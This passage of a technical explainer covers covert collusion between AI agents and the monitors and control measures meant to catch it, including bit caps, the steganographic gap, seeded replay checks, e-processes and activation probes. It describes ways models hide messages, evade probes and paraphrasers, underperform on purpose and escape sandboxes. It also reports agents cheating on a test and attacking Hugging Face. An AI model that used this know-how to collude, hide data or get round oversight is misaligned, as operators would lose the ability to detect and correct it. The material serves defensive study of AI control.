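For all one million patients, that is about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, which is roughly a millionth of the data. If the assistant leaked that many bits in random fragments, the receiver would get about as much text as one patient's record contains. By choosing what to leak, the assistant could use the same number of bits to identify all 1,000 patients with the diagnosis.

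### When a cap does help

According to Schroeder de Witt, a cap on leaked bits supports a conclusion about harm if the sender isn't strategic, if the two parties don't share enough knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or if the channel's capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

Schroeder de Witt counts an ordinary program as non-strategic because it has no preference between a credit score and a random piece of a record. But the programmer may have had a preference, so the condition has to cover the programmer too. Lampson's service owner could have written the billing program to encode one particular damaging fact, which would not require the program to reason. A reasoning agent could also find a damaging fact that nobody thought of in advance.

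It is also hard to be sure that two agents lack shared knowledge. Models trained on much the same text have a lot in common, and Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models converged on the same obvious choice. They seem to do this more or less reliably depending on whether they have interacted before or can refer to shared documents.

Keeping capacity below the entropy of the harmful fact prevents the receiver from learning the whole answer, but part of the answer may be enough. These are roughly the hidden bits that the assistant would need for different leaks about the million patients:

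| Hidden bits per patient | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|
| 0.0114 | Exactly which 1,000 patients have the diagnosis |
| 0.0067 | A list of 10,000 patients that includes all 1,000 |
| 0.0057 | Exactly which of the first 500,000 patients have it |
| 0.0033 | A list of 100,000 patients that includes all 1,000 |

With half the capacity, the assistant can still expose about half of the affected patients with certainty. With less than a third, it can rule out the diagnosis for 900,000 people and raise the probability tenfold for everyone else, which an unscrupulous insurer could use. Keeping capacity below the entropy is therefore not enough to prevent serious harm. Elsewhere in the same note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter and better test by requiring that the channel carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact.

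Pinsker's inequality shows how little that has to be. Suppose a message gives the receiver I nats of information about a fact, and the receiver then makes a decision that can do at most H of harm. Compared with making the same decisions equally often but without regard to the fact, the message can add at most

H × √(I/2)

to the expected harm. If the fact is as likely to be true as false, 0.01 bits of information let the receiver guess it correctly 56% of the time. The formula limits the added harm to 5.9% of H. Reducing that limit to 0.59% requires cutting the leak to 0.0001 bits, a hundredth as much. A leak of one full bit allows up to 59% of H, which is hardly any protection.

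A cap on bits therefore limits harm if each decision can do only limited damage and the cap is far below one bit per decision. Few practical channels are that narrow. At 0.3 bits per token, one token can carry 26 times the entropy of the diagnosis. The canonical interface replaces an agent's messages with fixed strings, but its limit in its test was still 0.163 bits per message, or 14 times the entropy of the diagnosis.

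Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, also concludes that narrowing a channel is not enough by itself. In Tailor's view, a security claim needs a verifier that checks every message before delivery, always gives the same result for the same message, and blocks any message it can't verify.

### Is it only compression, and do monitors improve too?

One objection is that this is merely compression, since the shared knowledge works like a codebook the two agents already have, and information theory has always allowed for codebooks. Schroeder de Witt accepts this, but says he is concerned with which information the agents choose to keep when they compress. He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, have long measured leaks by their value to an attacker rather than in bits. Their methods require the analyst to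 specify in advance what the attacker wants, but colluding agents can pick whichever fact does the most damage.

The objection does narrow what is new in the argument. A hospital that can list the facts it most needs to protect can use the older methods to work out how much each possible leak would be worth. Those methods help less with a damaging fact the hospital hasn't thought of, such as a combination of harmless-looking details that identifies a patient.

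Another objection is that better AI also makes better monitors. Schroeder de Witt replies that monitors and colluding agents don't benefit equally. A more capable monitor is better at reading messages, probing agents and narrowing channels. But agents can disguise what they write and use whatever channel capacity remains to send the most harmful fact. They can also authenticate their messages, proving who sent them, so that an overseer could no longer test an agent by posing as its accomplice. The skills that make agents useful, such as planning and writing software, also help them build hidden channels.

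This argument is plausible but unproven, and it mostly concerns defences that work on the channel itself. A more capable defender could also redesign a task so that the agent never sees the most damaging facts, or check the receiver's decisions before they take effect. Neither defence requires finding the hidden message. Schroeder de Witt himself recommends designing systems so that undetectable communication cannot cause unacceptable harm.

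### Measuring what a hidden message is worth

If harm depends on what the receiver does with a message, a monitor can try to measure how useful the message is. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues does this by comparing the suspected receiver's gain from a message with that of a trusted model that doesn't know the code. For each model, the gain is

I = U(with the message) − U(without it)

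where U is the best average score that the model can achieve on a chosen task. The gap and the normalised gap are

Δ = I(receiver) − I(trusted model)

normalised gap = Δ / I(receiver) = 1 − I(trusted model) / I(receiver)

In the earlier example, the receiver gained 30 points and the trusted model gained 5. The normalised gap is therefore 0.83, meaning the trusted model could not get 83% of the message's value to the receiver.

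The number of hidden bits does not measure how useful they are. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the right answer, but a thousand irrelevant bits produce none.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a task in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips and says which side is up at the end. They trained one small model to reason in plain words, another to use two codewords in place of "heads" and "tails", and a third to use four. Each model in turn served as the receiver and read its own reasoning, while another served as the trusted model. The test therefore concerned hidden reasoning within one model, but the same calculation applies when the sender and receiver are different models.

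| Codewords the receiver uses | Codewords the trusted model knows | Receiver's gain | Trusted model's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |

When the receiver and the trusted model were the same, the gap was close to zero. In the second and third rows, the trusted model lacks two codewords, yet the gaps are very different. A model that has some of the code can probably work out much of the rest. The gap also shrank when the trusted model had more time to reason, because it broke the code more often.

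### A signal that anyone can read

In another test, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. A rule based only on income and expenses would have matched just 70% of these decisions. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy.

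The test found no positive gap. With the summaries, the receiver and the trusted model both predicted about 88% of the loan decisions correctly, and the trusted model gained more from them because it started from a lower score. Neither could tell an applicant's nationality from the summary. The tone of the summaries did carry a signal, but Anwar and colleagues don't count it as steganography because any capable model could read it. The lack of a positive gap doesn't show that a message is harmless. A bank would still want to know that its summaries describe English and Welsh applicants differently.

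The gap was positive when the code was private. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to signal nationality in six different ways, two each through formatting, wording and meaning. The receiver got every loan decision right, while the trusted model got between 48% and 74% right, so the gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was partly an error, because the trusted model wasn't used to the style of those summaries. When it rewrote them in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap fell to about 35 points.

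Paraphrasing was a less dependable test for the same signals. A light paraphraser fully removed only one of the six. A more aggressive paraphraser disrupted the four that relied on formatting or wording, but left the two that relied on meaning almost intact and damaged the content of 16% of the summaries.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used paraphrasing to look for hidden reasoning. Its researchers train one copy of a base model on another model's original reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrased version, then compare the two. If the copies do equally well, the reasoning may have contained no hidden code, or the paraphraser may have failed to remove one. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a hidden code or damaged the reasoning itself.

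### What the gap requires and what it misses

To measure the steganographic gap, an auditor must be able to intercept a message, replay it to both models, and test how they respond without causing irreversible effects. The message must also make a difference while the test is running.

A model's written reasoning usually meets all three requirements. Messages between agents from different companies may not, because an auditor at one company often can't run the other company's agent.

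The auditor also has to choose a suitable trusted model, because if it is too weak, the gap can be positive even without a hidden message. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the message is just a noisy clue to a yes-or-no question. The receiver uses the clue well and answers correctly 69% of the time. The trusted model can only give the same answer every time and is right half the time, so the gap is 19 points.

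A receiver can also hide a real gap by deliberately doing badly. But ignoring the message completely would look suspicious, so the receiver has to do about as well as the trusted model, which is hard if the auditor keeps that model's identity secret or uses several trusted models.

The gap can be zero even when a message hides something and the measurements are perfect. Anwar and colleagues prove two such results. Both assume that the sender and receiver share a key, and that the trusted model lacks the key but is otherwise as capable as the receiver.

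In one of them, the test leaves out information that the receiver will have in real use. Suppose the harmful fact is a yes-or-no answer, and both agents can see a public signal that is "yes" or "no" at random. The sender encrypts only whether the answer matches the signal. In a test without the signal, even the receiver learns nothing useful from the message, so the gap is zero. With the signal, the receiver can work out the answer. A test can therefore miss collusion if it doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the agents will work.

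The other result is that for any finite list of test tasks, some hidden message helps with none of them but gives the receiver a perfect answer to a question outside the list. If that question has two equally likely answers, the auditor misses a gap of 50 points.

Adding tasks still helps, because hidden information can escape every test only if it is useless for every task on the list, so each new task can only reduce what a sender can hide. An auditor who knows which facts are most damaging, and can reproduce the conditions in which they matter, can therefore test for them and detect the leaks that Schroeder de Witt worries about most. Schroeder de Witt adds that detecting a message by its effects helps only if the effects are visible before the harm is done.

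### How far researchers have observed collusion

Rewards that don't quite match what designers want can unintentionally lead language models to collude in secret. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) showed this in reinforcement learning experiments where models learned to hide information in their messages to each other. Neither a monitor that read the messages nor a program that paraphrased them fully prevented it. In other experiments, by Motwani and colleagues and in *Despite Instructions* (2026), models passed on confidential information even though a monitor was watching and their instructions forbade it.

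Detection has had mixed results. Intelligibberish's *Your AI Agents Might Be Secretly Colluding* (2026) describes NARCBench, a study that looked for signs of collusion in models' internal activity. In situations unlike their training data, the detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.86 on the scale used in the routing test, where guessing gives 0.5. No single method caught every type of collusion.

Detectors of this kind need access to every model's internals, which companies rarely give each other. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, sets out an experiment for a monitor that sees only the agents' messages, which tools they use and when they act. In one of three settings, agents from competing suppliers bid for contracts, and some of them secretly agree on who should win each round, whom they can identify with just three bits if there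 are eight suppliers.

The design uses groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents in which none, a quarter or half collude. The monitor sees all, half or a quarter of the records and must keep its false-alarm rate to 1% or 0.1%. The colluders know how the detector works and can revise their code up to eight times to evade it. The paper's detection rates are placeholders that show what the results might look like, so nobody knows yet how well the detector works.

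Ghanem's theoretical limit follows from Pinsker's inequality and doesn't depend on those results. If colluders have a detection budget of 0.08 nats and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the monitor has at most a 20.1% chance of detecting them. If the messages are independent and equally revealing, a monitor that sees only a quarter of them has at most a 10.1% chance.

Ghanem also predicts a threshold number of hidden bits per round, below which no monitor of this kind can do better than chance. The square-root law implies that this threshold must fall as the number of rounds grows, unless the colluders can imitate normal behaviour exactly. Colluders can also spread a message over several sessions, which helps them if the monitor assesses each session separately.

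The largest known case of agents coordinating against the rules did not depend on hidden messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking skills, according to Greenblatt (2026). About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

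Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They could read what the agents had written to each other, so the incident was collusion, but not secret collusion in the sense of Motwani and colleagues. The agents did serious damage through messages that a monitor could have read if it had been watching the board.

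## What the limits imply for monitoring and AI control

An operator can change several of the quantities in the theorems, though not how clever the adversary is. Each change makes the system less useful or more expensive to run.

| What the operator changes | Mathematical result behind it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output randomness | A hidden message carries no more information than the entropy of the output | Less varied output, or the work of replaying it |
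| Number of uses | Undetectable sabotage grows with the square root of the number of tasks, perfectly hidden messages in proportion to it | Less useful work |
| Honest failure rate | Undetectable added failures grow with the square root of the honest failure rate | Better models or more checking |
| What the monitor sees | Extra observations never reduce the KL divergence | Privacy, access and computing power |
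| Harm per action | Added harm is at most H × TV | Delays and human approval |

### Replaying outputs from a recorded seed

Removing randomness from finished text can damage it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* tested a filter on nine ways of hiding data in an agent's messages. Changes that no reader would notice, such as deleting invisible characters, closed five. To close the other four, the filter had to rewrite spacing, punctuation and synonyms and block encoded data. These measures can spoil legitimate tables, code and attachments.

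Replay verification avoids this problem. The model still draws its words at random, but the server has to use a recorded seed, which leaves the server little freedom to hide anything. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a trusted gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate machine checks a random sample. The checker takes each logged answer and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position, given the logged text before it. If it wrote its own answer instead, the two texts would diverge after the first mismatch. Using the logged text also lets it process all positions at once, which for short texts is about three to five times as efficient as writing them.

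Rounding differences sometimes cause an honest server to return a token other than the prescribed one. The checker therefore estimates the probability that an honest server with that seed would produce each logged token, and flags tokens that are too unlikely.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper turns this kind of check into a limit on leaks. Suppose the checker rejects any answer of ℓ tokens whose honest probability, given the seed, is below 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers can pass. If an adversary tries to send n random bits in one answer, its chance of getting them all through exceeds that of blind guessing by at most

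(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

With 500 tokens and τ = 0.1 bits, at most 2⁵⁰ answers can pass, so one answer can reliably carry at most 50 bits. At most about 1 in 1,000 attempts to send 60 bits would succeed. The limit holds even if the adversary and its accomplice know the seed and the adversary has unlimited computing power.

The theorem also bounds the false-alarm rate, but that bound is no use in practice. It falls below 1 only if τ exceeds about 17 bits, the most a token can carry with a typical vocabulary, and at that setting the limit on leaks is useless. Operators therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate.

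Rinberg and colleagues measured leaks by generating answers to 500 real user prompts and counting the tokens that the checker would accept at each position. An adversary can send at most one bit where the checker would accept two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total came to less than 0.5% of what arbitrary tokens could carry, so a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days.

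The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, and the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² percent, or 1 in 10,000. The text of the results section doesn't settle which is right, but the plots use percentages, which suggests that the lower figure is intended. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) also read it that way in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Both rates are per token. At 1 in 10,000, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, and at 1%, more than 99% would.

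The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a server that can send arbitrary tokens, but even a simple gibberish filter would catch such a server. A perfectly hidden message in text with 0.3 bits of entropy per token is already much slower, and the replay limit of about 0.09 bits per token is only three or four times lower than that entropy. The replay limit is a worst case, though, and the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues confined to near-ties carried only 0.007 to 0.05 bits per token.

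Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for cases where the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In their experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of these positions, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token. The proof assumes that such positions occur independently and that the adversary can't search through many possible answers. An adversary might find prompts that produce more of these positions, which would raise the limit.

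### What replay leaves open

Replay requires an honest checker, secure logs, an unpredictable sample and no side channels. It also requires that the server can't choose the seed. Otherwise, the server could try seeds until the answer happened to encode the intended bits, and it would still pass every check. Sending ten bits this way would take about 1,000 tries per answer.

The sample also has to be large enough. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, an operator who checks 460 answers at random has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. But one answer may contain very little evidence. The operator would have to check 12,460 answers to have the same chance of including at least 100 that carry hidden data.

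A low rate per token can still add up to a large leak. Cankaya and colleagues apply a rate of 0.1 bits per token to a data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. If the adversary controlled all the output, it could send 40 million bits per second and leak a terabyte of weights in under three days. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 200 days, because that estimate assumes about a terabyte of traffic a day and the larger data centre would send about 70 times as much, counted the same way.

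The obvious remedy is to eliminate the rounding differences, so that any mismatch would be strong evidence of tampering. Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that replays can match exactly if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. They also say that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that allows exact replays of a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

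A server could still leak data in other ways, such as by faking hardware failures and choosing where each answer breaks off. Each faked failure could convey up to 13 bits. A data centre of that size would normally have about 96 failures a day, so a server that faked no more than that could leak about 1,250 bits a day. At that rate, it could leak a 256-bit key every five hours, but a terabyte would take more than 17 million years.

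Replay also doesn't protect against a model whose intended computation is harmful. It confirms that an answer came from the approved model. If that model is backdoored or works against its operators, it will produce the same harmful answer on the trusted machine. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Replay therefore defends against compromised servers, but AI control needs other measures too.

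### Why a decoder's accuracy can mislead

Rinberg and colleagues measure capacity by counting everything the checker would accept. Many tests of other defences instead use an encoder to hide some bits and a decoder to recover them. A common shortcut then converts the decoder's accuracy a into a capacity of 1 − h(a), where h(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a.

Even for a channel that carries nothing, this shortcut gives a slightly positive capacity, 0.0007 bits on average in a test with 1,000 bits. The reference-monitor paper therefore recommends estimating the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits from a table of how often each combination occurred. This estimate also tends to be too high, so the paper subtracts

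(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

for a table with r rows and c columns based on N samples. With two rows, two columns and 1,000 samples, the correction is also 0.0007 bits.

An error that small hardly matters, and overestimating a leak is the safer mistake. But the shortcut can also underestimate a leak. Suppose a decoder reads every 0 correctly but misreads half of the 1s as 0s. Its accuracy is 75%, which the shortcut converts to 0.19 bits. The mutual information is actually 0.31 bits, because the decoder is always right when it reports a 1.

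Even a correct estimate of mutual information applies only to the encoder and decoder tested. In one of the paper's experiments, the sender hid a secret in the lowest of the eight bits that describe the amount of blue in each pixel. Reducing the colours to seven bits cut the receiver's accuracy to 50%, but the receiver still recovered everything when the sender used the next bit up. Reducing the colours to six bits defeated both versions, but according to the paper, a sender could move up another bit.

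The paper reports zero remaining capacity for 14 of its 15 encoders, but this doesn't rule out a better encoder. A safety argument requires an upper bound on how much a channel can carry, and testing a particular decoder gives only a lower bound. An upper bound can come, for example, from counting the tokens a checker would accept or the fixed strings a canonical interface can pass on.

### Fewer uses or more evidence

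Operators can also limit how much the model writes or does. The amount of information a model can send with perfect secrecy grows in proportion to its traffic, so halving the traffic halves the amount that can leak. Rinberg and colleagues recommend capping outgoing traffic, which they say Anthropic already does, and releasing an answer only if it matches an incoming request.

Limiting how much work the model does works less well against sabotage. For an adversary with a budget of 0.08 nats and an honest failure rate of 1%, cutting the work from a million tasks to 10,000 reduces the number of failures it can add undetected from about 40 to 4. The operator loses 99% of the useful work to prevent 90% of the sabotage, and the proportion of sabotaged tasks rises tenfold.

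Pooling evidence across sessions limits the adversary more, without reducing the amount of work done. Suppose a monitor divides a million tasks into 100 sessions and judges each one separately. The adversary can then produce 0.08 nats of evidence in every session and add about 4 failures each time, or 400 in total. If the monitor judges all the sessions together, the same behavior produces 8 nats of evidence, and the best test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to less than 0.05. To stay within 0.08 nats overall, the adversary can add only 40 failures.

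The operator has to decide which records to pool. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an adversary might concentrate a leak in one user's answers, spread it over the first token of many users' answers, or use a single processor. Pooling by user would catch the first leak much more easily than the other two. Pooling also means keeping records for longer, which reduces privacy.

Checking the total repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run separately on 100 independent honest sessions, has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues limit this risk with a running score called an e-process, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts.

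The score starts at 1. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might multiply the score by 5 after each answer with a mismatch and by 5/9 after each answer without one. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. By Ville's inequality, an honest server's score then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. If an attack causes suspicious mismatches in half of the answers, the score typically reaches 200 after about ten answers.

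The actual monitor combines seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity, and adjusts the factors as it goes. Its total false-alarm probability is at most 1%, including the risk of error in measuring honest behaviour. On four models, it caught every attack by a server that didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first token rated "dangerous" by Rinberg and colleagues' method missed all of these attacks and flagged every honest series of 250 answers in the comparison.

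Attacks that used the seed were harder to detect, and the results varied by model. The e-process detected every attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. But on the two models with the most rounding mismatches, it detected almost none. The guarantee depends on the prompts, hardware and software staying the same as when the operator measured honest behaviour. An adversary that can change the mix of prompts might cause false alarms, or conceal a leak if the change makes honest mismatches rarer.

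### Why reliability helps

An adversary can hide extra failures only among accidental ones. By the earlier formula, with a budget of 0.08 nats, the most it can add in a million tasks is:

| Honest failure rate | Accidental failures | Undetectable added failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4 |

Making the model a hundred times as reliable reduces undetectable sabotage by a factor of ten. People can also examine 100 failures one by one more easily than 10,000, and may find evidence that a count would miss. Unlike most defences, reliability is something operators want anyway, although achieving it may take more computing power, more checking or a narrower range of tasks.

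These limits don't constrain an adversary that gambles on failing every task at once, so the monitor still needs to be able to halt the model. Reliable task performance doesn't prevent leaks either, since a model can do its tasks perfectly while hiding data in its wording.

### Reading the model's internals

In principle, extra observations never make an adversary harder to detect, so monitors can benefit from reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

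Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested this by training five open models to leak a four-character secret from the prompt through their word choice. The monitor used probes, small statistical models trained to recover the secret from the activations. At least one of two types of probe detected each leaking model. After the models were trained further to evade the probes, neither type detected any of the five, but the receiver could still recover the whole secret in 58% to 79% of cases.

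The paper's theorems explain how this is possible. They split the model's internal state into one part that produces the content of the answer and another that reflects only the phrasing of the prompt. Suppose that for any given content and secret, the content part has the same distribution as in an honest model. The content part then reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the content itself reveals, and the phrasing part is independent of the secret. If a receiver can still read the secret from the answer, the secret must lie in the combination of the two parts. In the same way, two coins can reveal a bit by whether they match, even though neither coin reveals anything alone.

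A second theorem shows how to counter this. Let S be the secret, C the content, and δ the uncertainty about the secret that remains after someone reads the answer. If the leftover freedom in phrasing has an entropy below

H(S|C) − δ

the content part can't have its honest distribution. Four characters, each drawn at random from 95, have an entropy of 26.3 bits. A model that always delivers such a secret must therefore leave a trace in the content part if there are fewer than 26.3 bits of leftover freedom.

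Westphal and colleagues reduced this freedom by giving the models only prompts that followed the template "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" Both types of probe could again distinguish all five leaking models from honest ones, and the leaking models still passed on the secrets accurately.

The theorem guarantees only that the distributions differ, perhaps by too little for a real probe to detect. It also assumes that the internal state divides cleanly, which the paper describes as a simplification. To use the method, a monitor needs access to the activations and has to put known secrets in the prompts to train its probes. The method is therefore better suited to testing a model before release than to monitoring ordinary conversations. A model that recognised the test might also stop leaking until the test ended.

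### When models reason less visibly

Many monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. Recent evidence suggests that some of them are becoming less likely to hold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The best earlier model tested could solve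 only six-minute problems this way.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified information out of their written reasoning when told to, although this remains difficult over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave information out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can reason better without written steps, as can models with certain architectural changes. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as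 models improve.

In the sabotage example, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning could lose most of its advantage over counting failures if deliberate failures left fewer signs in that reasoning. With about ten deliberate failures in 10,000 tasks, the best test on the failure count has error rates that add up to 0.62. If each deliberate failure also has a 20% chance of leaving a clear sign in the reasoning, and honest reasoning never contains such a sign, the monitor catches 86% of attacks with no false alarms. If the chance of a sign falls to 2%, it catches only 18% that way, though failure counts would still help.

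AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. According to the article, when Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of its attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions, so monitoring actions still has some value.

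Outside monitors see even less of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what companies let customers see as of May 2026. It found that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary may omit the detail that would reveal an adversary. Giving outside monitors more access may expose trade secrets or users' private data.

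### Limiting the harm of each action

A cap on harm is the only measure in the opening table that still works if the monitor detects nothing. Suppose an agent could lose $1 million a week, and a cap now limits that to $50,000 without a person's approval. With a total variation of 0.2, the limit on the expected added loss falls from $200,000 to $10,000. Even if an adversary evades the monitor, the loss can't exceed $50,000 unless somebody approves a bad payment.

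Delays can have a similar effect. If payments become final only after a day, an alarm an hour after a payment can still prevent the loss, whereas an alarm after the payment is final only helps with the investigation. Delays also slow down work and leave more decisions to people, who may start approving requests without reading them. Some harms are hard to limit this way, such as the leak of a secret, which nobody can take back once the receiver has it.

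### From "low capacity" to "safe"

Even if an adversary can leak at most 0.1 bits per token, an operator needs several further assumptions to conclude that the model is safe.

The figure has to be a true upper limit that covers every channel. A limit on text, for example, leaves out the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that even if a gateway holds messages and releases them in batches every ten milliseconds, the number of data packets in each batch could carry up to 19 bits, or 1,900 bits per second on one connection. Sending a fixed number of packets on a fixed schedule would close most of this channel, but would add some delay and waste some bandwidth.

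The total also has to stay small, which depends on the amount of traffic as well as the rate per token.

Even a small total has to be harmless, which the strategic confinement problem makes doubtful and a zero steganographic gap can't prove.

The argument also assumes that the adversary needs to send information. But a model can sabotage a critical task, approve a doctored loan application or give bad advice without leaking anything. For these harms, the rate at which an honest model fails and the cap on harm per action matter more than the capacity of any channel.

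Finally, the operator has to repeat the measurement whenever the model, the mix of prompts or the hardware changes, because any of these can alter both the capacity and the false-alarm rate.

A low capacity supports narrower claims. If a server sends 10 billion tokens a day, each carrying at most 0.1 bits, and the assumptions behind replay hold, leaking a terabyte of weights through its text would take about 22 years, but a short cryptographic key could still leak quickly.
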